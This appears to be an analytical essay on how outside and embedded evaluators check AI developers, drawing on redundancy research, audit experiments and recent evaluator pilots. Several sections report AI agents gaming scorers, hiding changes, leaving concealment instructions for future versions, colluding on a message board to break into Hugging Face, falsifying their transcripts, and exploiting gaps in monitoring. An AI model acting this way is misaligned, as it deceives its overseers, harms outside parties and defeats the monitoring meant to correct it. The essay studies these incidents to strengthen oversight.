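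*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. A model that grades another will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it tends to score weaker models too highly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. None of these experiments measured how well AI tools find safety flaws, so the correlation of 0.56 is only a reason for caution. A sensible precaution would be for people to read a random sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag.

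### Guards who rely on each other

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make these sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his reasons at length.

An extra component can add a new way for the whole system to fail. A second jet engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first fails, but it can also explode and destroy the first. Sagan assumes for illustration that 40% of engine failures disable all the engines. If each engine also had a 1% chance of failing on a flight, an aircraft with one engine would lose all power on 1% of flights, one with two engines on 0.8%, and one with three on 1.2%. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the exploding engine is a guard who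 secretly works for the attackers. At an AI developer, it could be an evaluator who leaks a version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

People may also take less care when they think somebody else will catch the problem, which Sagan calls social shirking. Engineers can easily overlook this danger because people, unlike machines, know when they have backups. A tired safety researcher might let an ambiguous result pass because outside evaluators will see the model next week. The evaluators might assume the staff have already ruled out the obvious explanations.

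Sagan's remaining concern is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes bigger risks because it feels safer. He gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after seals in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. Managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, first supported delaying the launch but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of a backup seal. The cold affected both seals. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch or to NASA's habits in judging risk, so the case doesn't prove Sagan's point. Still, an AI developer could easily shorten its own tests because several outside organisations have agreed to do theirs.

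Sagan showed how extra guards could backfire, but how often they do depends on how much people relax. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, showed how sensitive the result is to this assumption. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that everyone keeps 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness after each addition. The chance that at least one guard succeeds then changes as follows.

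| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Guards relax in all three columns, but six guards are useless in one column and almost perfect in another. Bunn thought Sagan's version less plausible, because experienced people protect many sites with large guard forces, and noted that no public data settled the matter.

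People can also work better when others share the task. Some American guards had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected them to be more likely to stay and fight in a stronger force. Similarly, a researcher who knows that outsiders will repeat her test has good reason to get it right. Whether outside auditors make an internal team more or less careful may depend on whether anyone will find out what the team missed.

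In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Infiltrators among the guards could make a larger force less secure. Shirking alone wasted effort without reducing security, but it worsened the damage from infiltrators. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security either, but it left the system more vulnerable. These results depend partly on an assumption that guards never lose more than 45% of their effectiveness. They fit the two-team example, where relaxing left the developer worse off than having only the original insiders, but only when the teams also tended to miss the same flaws.

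### Finding a flaw and getting it fixed

The calculations so far cover only whether somebody finds a flaw. A flaw that everyone knows about can still hurt people if nobody fixes it.

In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined the quality of a financial audit as the market's estimate of the chance that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. That estimate may be higher or lower than the real chance. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions. For an AI developer, the chance that the developer acts on the report also matters.

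Suppose the two teams with r = 0.5 find 85% of flaws between them, somebody reports 80% of those clearly to a person who could fix them, and the developer fixes 70% of the flaws it hears about. The developer then fixes 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 48%, of all flaws. If the teams' misses became fully independent, they would find 94% of flaws, and the share fixed would rise to 53%. If instead the developer fixed 90% of the flaws it heard about, the share would rise to 61%. With these invented numbers, getting managers to respond would help more than making the teams less alike.

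A second team can be useful even if it finds nothing new. Suppose a developer's staff discover that the system monitoring its AI agents ignores an entire type of task, but their manager postpones the fix until after the launch. If an outside evaluator finds the same gap and can take it to the board, the developer may fix it before the launch. Counting only the flaws that outsiders found first would miss this benefit.

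People who would rely mainly on staff are right that staff can often fix a problem on the day they find it, but their critics are also right that staff may have nobody to tell except the manager who wants to launch. The two sides are partly arguing about different steps, fixing problems and reporting them, and a developer could be strong at one and weak at the other.

### Measuring whether the checks add up

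Developers and evaluators could replace the invented numbers with real ones by planting problems. Someone from neither the inside nor the outside team could hide 100 problems in a test copy of a developer's systems, such as agents missing from the monitor's records or harmful actions disguised as routine ones. The two teams would search separately, and that person would record which problems each team found.

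If the insiders missed 20 of 100 planted flaws and the outsiders missed 30, about 6 flaws would escape both teams if their misses were independent. If 15 escaped both, the teams' weaknesses would clearly overlap, since independent teams would miss that many together only about once in a thousand trials. A trial with only 20 planted flaws would be much less informative. The same rate of overlap would mean three joint misses, and independent teams would have at least that many about one time in nine.

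The same method could show whether insiders relax when they expect outsiders to check their work. In a random half of the trials, the developer would tell its staff that outsiders would check the system after them. If staff missed more flaws in those trials, they were probably relying on the outsiders. If they missed fewer, expecting a second check had made them more careful.

Bunn recommended something similar for nuclear guards. American nuclear sites already staged mock attacks, and he wanted to use their results to study how the size of a guard force affected its performance. He also saw two problems with these tests that would also apply at AI developers. The guards knew when a mock attack was coming, so they were unlikely to slack off during it, and they might not design a test that could reveal their own shirking. At an AI developer, outsiders could plant a few flaws without warning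 during ordinary work, with the board's permission and precautions against real harm.

People can plant only the kinds of flaws they have thought of, so developers should also keep records of real ones. For each flaw, the record would include who found it and when, what access they had, who had already looked and missed it, and when the developer fixed it. After a year or two, these records would show whether outsiders mostly find new problems or confirm known ones, and whose reports lead to fixes.

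The records could also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, using a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the insiders have found 40 flaws and the outsiders 30, with 20 on both lists. The outsiders have found half of the insiders' flaws, so if the teams work independently, the outsiders have probably found about half of all flaws, which would put the total at about 60. The two teams have found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 would remain. But if both teams tend to find the easy flaws, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low. A developer would therefore need the results from planted flaws to know whether to trust a low estimate.

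## What outsiders find, and how access limits it

Outside evaluators have found real problems with little more than a few weeks' access to a model. Before OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, METR tested it for three weeks and found that it tried to cheat in about 1–2% of test cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one timed task, o3 replaced the functions that measured its running time with code that returned much shorter times. In a separate test, Apollo Research gave the model a budget of 100 computing units. The model raised part of its allocation to 500 and hid the change when it reported back.

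Outsiders also find flaws in products. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws that could have let an attacker take over that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. The center at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

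Outsiders can add to what insiders know, even with modest access. But testing a finished model can't reveal every kind of problem.

### What a finished model doesn't show

Apollo Research thinks these tests come too late to catch problems that arise during training or internal use. In one case OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who received only the finished model and saw nothing wrong couldn't tell whether later training had removed this behaviour or made the model better at hiding it.

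In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outsiders also assess training runs. It argued that a scheming model would need two things to escape detection: skill at acting covertly and reasoning that is hard to read. If it lacked either, evaluators could find good evidence of its aims. A half-trained model might already have bad aims but still conceal them poorly, so testing checkpoints, the versions that developers save during training, could reveal something that the final version hides.

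Apollo concedes that this helps only if scheming is much easier to detect during training than afterwards. If a model hid its aims well throughout, neither approach would work. Nobody knows yet which case is closer to the truth, and Apollo has a stake in the answer because it does this kind of assessment. Training records also help answer simpler questions. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gives an example in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, an outsider needs the training data and logs to find out whether the developer trained it for that test.

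The final version is even harder to judge if the model recognises that it is being tested. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the awareness and decreased when they strengthened it.

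METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that models can be dangerous while developers are using them internally. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. But it objects to treating a model as completely safe before release, and wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier. Eighteen months later, an unreleased OpenAI model helped break into another company.

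### Testing the monitors from inside

A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

One flaw could make the monitoring system misclassify what internal agents were doing, making their actions much less likely to be monitored. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw lay in how the monitor connected to the company's other systems, so an outsider working remotely on a copy of the monitor might never have found it. Developers could build a realistic copy, but those systems change constantly, and the outsider would have trouble confirming that the copy still matched.

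METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did a similar exercise at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave the two researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found that OpenAI's coding agents might be able to get around security restrictions and do anything their user had permission to do.

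The two researchers also estimated that between 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The monitor therefore couldn't have caught anything in the remaining 6% to 25%. The range is wide, but a tester who could only send questions to a model couldn't have made this estimate.

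OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. They assessed the monitor as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. An auditor who stays longer can repeat an attack after a fix to see whether it still works.

These two exercises are the best evidence so far that outsiders find things insiders miss. One or two people needed only three weeks to find flaws in systems that the companies' own engineers had built and had ample opportunity to test. But the exercises don't show that outsiders are better at this work. That comparison would require knowing how many flaws the developers' staff had already found and fixed, and how many they would have found with three free weeks and instructions to break the monitor.

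### Six days inside OpenAI

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store that OpenAI's agents shared. Hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how ExploitGym would score their work.

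OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They agreed on the terms on July 29 and planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the fullest public account by outsiders of an incident inside an AI developer.

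OpenAI handed over about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, at a typical three-quarters of a word per token. The team therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits.

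They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One agent acted as a coordinator and, at its busiest, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others cheat.

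The agents had also learned to falsify their records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases the team noticed were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

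### How far to trust the findings

Outsiders who depend on a developer for data have to ask what it left out. For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. That selection could easily have missed agents that used the board to cheat but didn't join the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for use of the board. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this, the team concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

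This was a good check, because a gap in the transcripts would have shown up as messages with no author. It would not have detected agents missing from both sets of records, both of which came from OpenAI. The team knew that agents had exchanged some messages elsewhere, but thought these were a small minority.

The investigators couldn't question the main model in the attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they had to know what to ask for. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had put the data together.

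A more serious weakness is the team's heavy use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. The model made errors that the team took some time to catch. Its summaries were often written from the point of view of whichever agent they described, so they may have made the agents look more honest or better organised than they were. It also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check.

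Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators saw no sign that it had misled them, but they couldn't rule it out. The size of the board is probably the most reliable finding, since anyone with the records could recount the entries. The account of why agents acted as they did depends more on excerpts that Sol selected. A second team using a different model could test that account, as could people reading a random sample of transcripts in full.

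The investigation's scope left out the most important questions about prevention, so deeper access to the same records would not have answered them. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, and what the agents did and why. These did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. OpenAI had said in a public talk that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and an outsider might well have asked why they could still do so in July.

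Many AI safety researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that outsiders permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the attack, according to TecnoAndroid. Those outsiders could have had two months to notice the message boards, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to act on their warning. Tests before release would almost certainly not have prevented the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so those tests would not have covered it. METR did evaluate Sol before its release and published a summary on June 26, less than two weeks before the first message on the board. But testing one copy of a model alone can't show what hundreds of copies will do once they can communicate.

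### What the chief executives promised and what OpenAI delivered

Two weeks after that investigation appeared, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised outsiders "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, but that is much weaker than a commitment.

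Anthropic has since given METR nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. OpenAI's four pilots, announced in November, are narrower. The table combines the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes, Transluce's own terms, and reports by UA.News and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Dashes mark details missing from these accounts.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
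|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second review, of the monitor, still under discussion | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| Length | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
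| Models | Selected released and unreleased models, and checkpoints | Checkpoints from the chosen run | A handful, including at least one internal model | Internal workings of models in training |
| Records | Relevant code, training data, training runs with reasoning and rewards, monitoring flags | What the model did in training and tests; monitoring records | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | – |
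| Staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | – | None listed in its terms | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The model may learn during this training that cheating earns rewards, so METR's pilot could be the most revealing of the four. Within the chosen training run, METR decides what to look for and how to test for it, and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

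Apollo's pilot also covers much more than testing a finished model. It will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that models don't try to do so in demanding tests, that they haven't tried in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Checking the last two requires evidence from inside the company. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, although it has promised not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable.

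These projects are useful, but they don't match what Altman promised. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which would also examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow access and that only two seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

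Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been its technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" and said the company now wanted to walk it back quietly. He thinks embedded auditing can achieve its aims only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than a specific job.

OpenAI answers that it is giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI also has a process for giving assessors formal statements about what they learned informally.

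That answer is reasonable for questions both sides have already thought of. Apollo doesn't need to read every Slack channel to find out whether a training run rewarded deception. But an evaluator confined to agreed questions is unlikely to learn that a team has been running unregistered agents, which is the kind of thing employees mention in passing. Mowshowitz is right that people should welcome the pilots, since OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible partners, and should also say clearly that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

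The pilots won't settle the argument soon. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December, so its findings can't be complete before January 2027. Apollo's four-month pilot can't end before March, though Apollo may publish the first of its two reports earlier.

### Seven choices

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* appeared soon after the chief executives' pledges and was the first detailed account of what keeping them might involve. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that developers and evaluators need to settle before an assessment starts.

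1. What can the evaluators examine? At a minimum, they should look at the monitoring of internal agents, at the permissions and security controls that restrain those agents, and at whether models behave as intended throughout their lives.
2. How do they gather information? They should have access to systems, staff and documents, on the same terms as employees who assess similar risks. A developer that refuses a request should give its reasons.
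3. How long do they stay? A visit can have a fixed or flexible length, but Charnock and colleagues want the work to be continuous, so that evaluators can follow changes and test fixes.
4. When does an assessment take place? The options include times that suit the developer, a regular schedule, a response to an incident, and unannounced visits. Under a continuous arrangement, serious incidents and major changes should prompt targeted investigations.
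5. What terms govern it? The two sides should agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection.
6. What does the public learn? Developers could disclose nothing, or only that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues want a detailed report at least every quarter.
7. Who hears about serious problems? A named senior employee should be responsible for the response, and the board or another oversight body should hear about anything serious or unresolved. Eventually, governments should hear about the worst cases if nobody else has dealt with them.

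OpenAI's pilots differ most from these recommendations on the second and third questions. Continuous work could be especially valuable because safeguards change quickly. For example, METR and Redwood estimated what OpenAI monitored under a system that the company was already replacing with a larger one.

Many organisations could not yet work continuously at every developer. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits of flexible length as a temporary substitute and acknowledge that embedded work may take evaluators away from testing models before release.

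### The security cost of going deeper

Embedding evaluators at a developer can be safer than giving them equally deep remote access. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole those credentials might be able to copy a model or remove its safeguards. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR, an evaluator, used for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Embedded evaluators can instead work on the developer's machines on site, as researchers from METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, where they also had escorts.

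Outsiders working inside a developer may overhear a conversation about an unannounced model or pick up a training technique that a rival would want. Reuters found that AI companies worry about this, according to CNA. Developers can restrict what evaluators take home, keep them away from unrelated work, log what they open and bar them from joining a competitor for a period. In the United States, some senior bank examiners have to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that a similar rule could make an embedded evaluator less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who is free to move there directly.

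Most of these precautions also reduce what an evaluator can discover. An escort may make employees less frank, and an evaluator who never overhears conversations won't learn about an unregistered agent from them. Developers should apply the strictest rules to the material that would do the most damage if it leaked, such as model weights and training methods. An evaluator doesn't need to see either to learn which agents run unmonitored.

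Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need privacy, to protect their unpublished test questions. If a developer saw the questions, it could train a model to answer them, on purpose or by accident. The questions are harder to hide when evaluators work on the developer's machines, so some tests may still be better done elsewhere.

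### What each depth of access can establish

Finding one flaw is much easier than showing that none remain, however much access evaluators have. A single method of escaping the monitor proves that an agent could escape it, but if evaluators searched for three weeks without finding one, they would know only that their own attempts had failed. Deeper access lets evaluators look in more places and understand what they see.

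| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | That the model has a dangerous ability, or misbehaves in a particular test | How it behaves when it doesn't detect a test; what happened in training or internal use |
| Internal models, their raw reasoning, and information the company supplies | What unreleased models can do, and some of the reasoning behind misbehaviour | Whether the company's account of its own safeguards is complete |
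| Checkpoints and training records | When a behaviour first appeared, and whether training rewarded it | Whether a model hid its aims throughout; how staff use it day to day |
| A short visit with access to live systems | That a safeguard has a particular flaw, and roughly how much it covers | Whether fixes work later; problems outside the agreed scope |
| Continuous, employee-like access | Whether fixes last, and whether daily practice follows company policy | That nobody has concealed anything, or that no flaws remain |

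For its report on four developers in early 2026, METR could test the developers' internal models itself, but it relied on what the companies told it for much of the rest.

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. Biologists outside the company can learn a lot about whether a model would help a novice make a weapon by questioning a version without its filters. But questioning a developer's chatbot can't confirm that the developer monitors every internal agent, because that is a claim about the developer's own computers.

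## Who pays, appoints and edits the outside evaluator

An evaluator with good access may find a serious flaw in an agent monitor but describe it mildly so that the developer will invite the evaluator back. Readers would then learn little more from the report than from the developer's own summary. An outside evaluation therefore adds a separate check only if the evaluator is free to report what it finds. People disagree about whether an evaluator can have that freedom when the developer chooses it, pays it or edits its report.

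A clean report is weaker evidence if the evaluator withholds some of the flaws it finds. Suppose, for illustration, that one monitor in five has a serious flaw and that an evaluator finds 70% of these flaws. If the evaluator reports every flaw it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 7%. If it reports only half of them, a clean report lowers the chance to only 14%. Its unfavourable reports remain believable, because a developer's influence would push it towards favourable ones.

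### How developers can influence evaluators

A developer can influence an evaluator without offering a bribe or asking for a good result.

- **Fees.** An evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer can't easily afford to lose it.
- **Other business.** A consultancy may earn much more from selling the developer's products than from evaluating them.
- **Future jobs.** Someone who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason not to annoy it now.
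- **Repeat access.** Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to let it in again.
- **Staff approval.** A developer that can reject individual evaluators can keep out the awkward ones.
- **Scope.** The developer can steer an assessment towards questions on which it expects to do well.
- **Publication.** A developer that can edit or delay a report may remove the evidence that would worry readers.

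*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also raises the issue of evaluators holding shares in AI companies. Many people with the right skills come from these companies, and they often can't sell their shares for some time after leaving.

Most evaluators would say that none of this affects their conclusions. They may sincerely believe that and still be wrong, so the useful evidence comes from comparing what auditors report under different arrangements.

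### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence of this kind comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to send its regulator an environmental audit by a private auditor. Traditionally, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

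A lottery placed about half the plants under a new arrangement, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. For the plants in the first group, the researchers made these changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random. A plant could no longer look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor could no longer win next year's contract by being lenient.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements.
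3. They sent engineers to a random sample of plants soon after the audit to repeat the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the traditional arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

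Emissions from the plants in that group also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

A lottery divided the plants, so the two groups should have been similar at the start, and the new arrangement probably caused the later differences. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at about the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new arrangement applied. They evidently knew how to measure smoke correctly, and did so where an honest report would not lose them business.

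The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. A central fund without repeated measurements might have achieved much less.

### What carries over to AI

To keep auditors honest, Gujarat already required them to have the regulator's approval and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Most plants over the particle limit still received clean reports. This is a good reason to doubt that accreditation and rotation would be enough for AI if developers kept choosing and paying their evaluators.

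However, the 80% figure does not carry over to AI. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading in a day and compare the two numbers, but if METR doubts that a model could hide its aims and another evaluator disagrees, both may be honest. Repeated measurements would work better for claims about things people can count or reproduce, such as the share of agent traffic that a monitor covers.

Randomly assigning evaluators would also be harder for AI than for smoke measurement. One qualified engineer can usually measure smoke as well as another, but a biologist can't replace a specialist in model deception.

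The Gujarat plants' owners also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could close the plants or cut off their power and water. Few AI evaluators report to anyone with such powers, so more honest evaluations might not change developers' behaviour as much.

Finally, the Gujarat auditors were mostly obscure, while METR and Apollo Research publish under well-known names and would suffer if caught inventing results. They are therefore less likely to lie outright. A more realistic worry is that they might soften a conclusion or accept a narrow question.

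Even so, a famous name and a great deal to lose don't guarantee that an auditor will be honest. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, which collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. A single scandal can't prove that the consulting fees were to blame, since Andersen had an audit fee to protect too. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence of cause.

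### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test models and their safeguards, and look for signs that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the work, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic also noted that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet. Until one does, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The urgency is a fair reason not to wait, since a fund for the whole industry could take years to set up and Accenture can supply more people than the nonprofits can.

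The larger problem is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which Anthropic says has its own teams and sales strategy. Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to help clients use Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers. If Faculty published something alarming about Claude, Accenture's own sales could suffer.

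Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic says in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* that Accenture also plans to evaluate other AI developers. Doing business with both Anthropic and OpenAI may discourage Accenture from favouring either one, but it gives Accenture a reason to reassure customers about both.

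The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers, came out on the day Anthropic announced the deal. It rules out other significant business between evaluators and developers, a condition Accenture clearly doesn't meet. The direct fee alone would be acceptable under the letter, provided it didn't depend on what Faculty found.

The letter also calls for several evaluators with different expertise, protection from retaliation, and funding that does not depend on favourable reports. Its signatories include the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, whose organisations compete with Accenture for this role. They therefore have an interest in strict rules, but the conditions resemble those that other professions adopted after scandals.

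Faculty may do excellent work, and readers should take any flaw it reports seriously. If it reports no problems, they should count that as a separate check only where someone without Accenture's interests can repeat the test.

### Evaluators who take no fee

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations. Its supporters include charitable foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled philanthropic funds and the UK AI Security Institute. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for their pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI will cover only computing, equipment and temporary workspace.

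Donations let evaluators work without charging developers, but they are hard to rely on. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and beginning partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. It was still looking for long-term donors who would regularly give a million dollars or more, and its leaders spent much of their time raising money. An evaluator in that position may find it hard to refuse a developer's fee.

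Donors can have interests too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found overlap among the boards and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that directs donations to the causes it thinks will do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI catastrophe.

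These overlaps don't show that any finding was wrong, and they could create pressure in opposite directions. A donor who fears catastrophe may welcome an alarming report, while a donor who owns shares in a developer may prefer a reassuring one. Readers can't tell from a list of donors which of them own such shares.

There is more direct evidence that repeat access affects what unpaid evaluators write. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents that broke into Hugging Face, they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They disclosed this and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Reuters reported in October 2026 that they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they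 drafted, edited and redacted the report.

METR and Redwood deserve credit for this admission, which also shows that refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says it aloud.

### Who decides what the public reads

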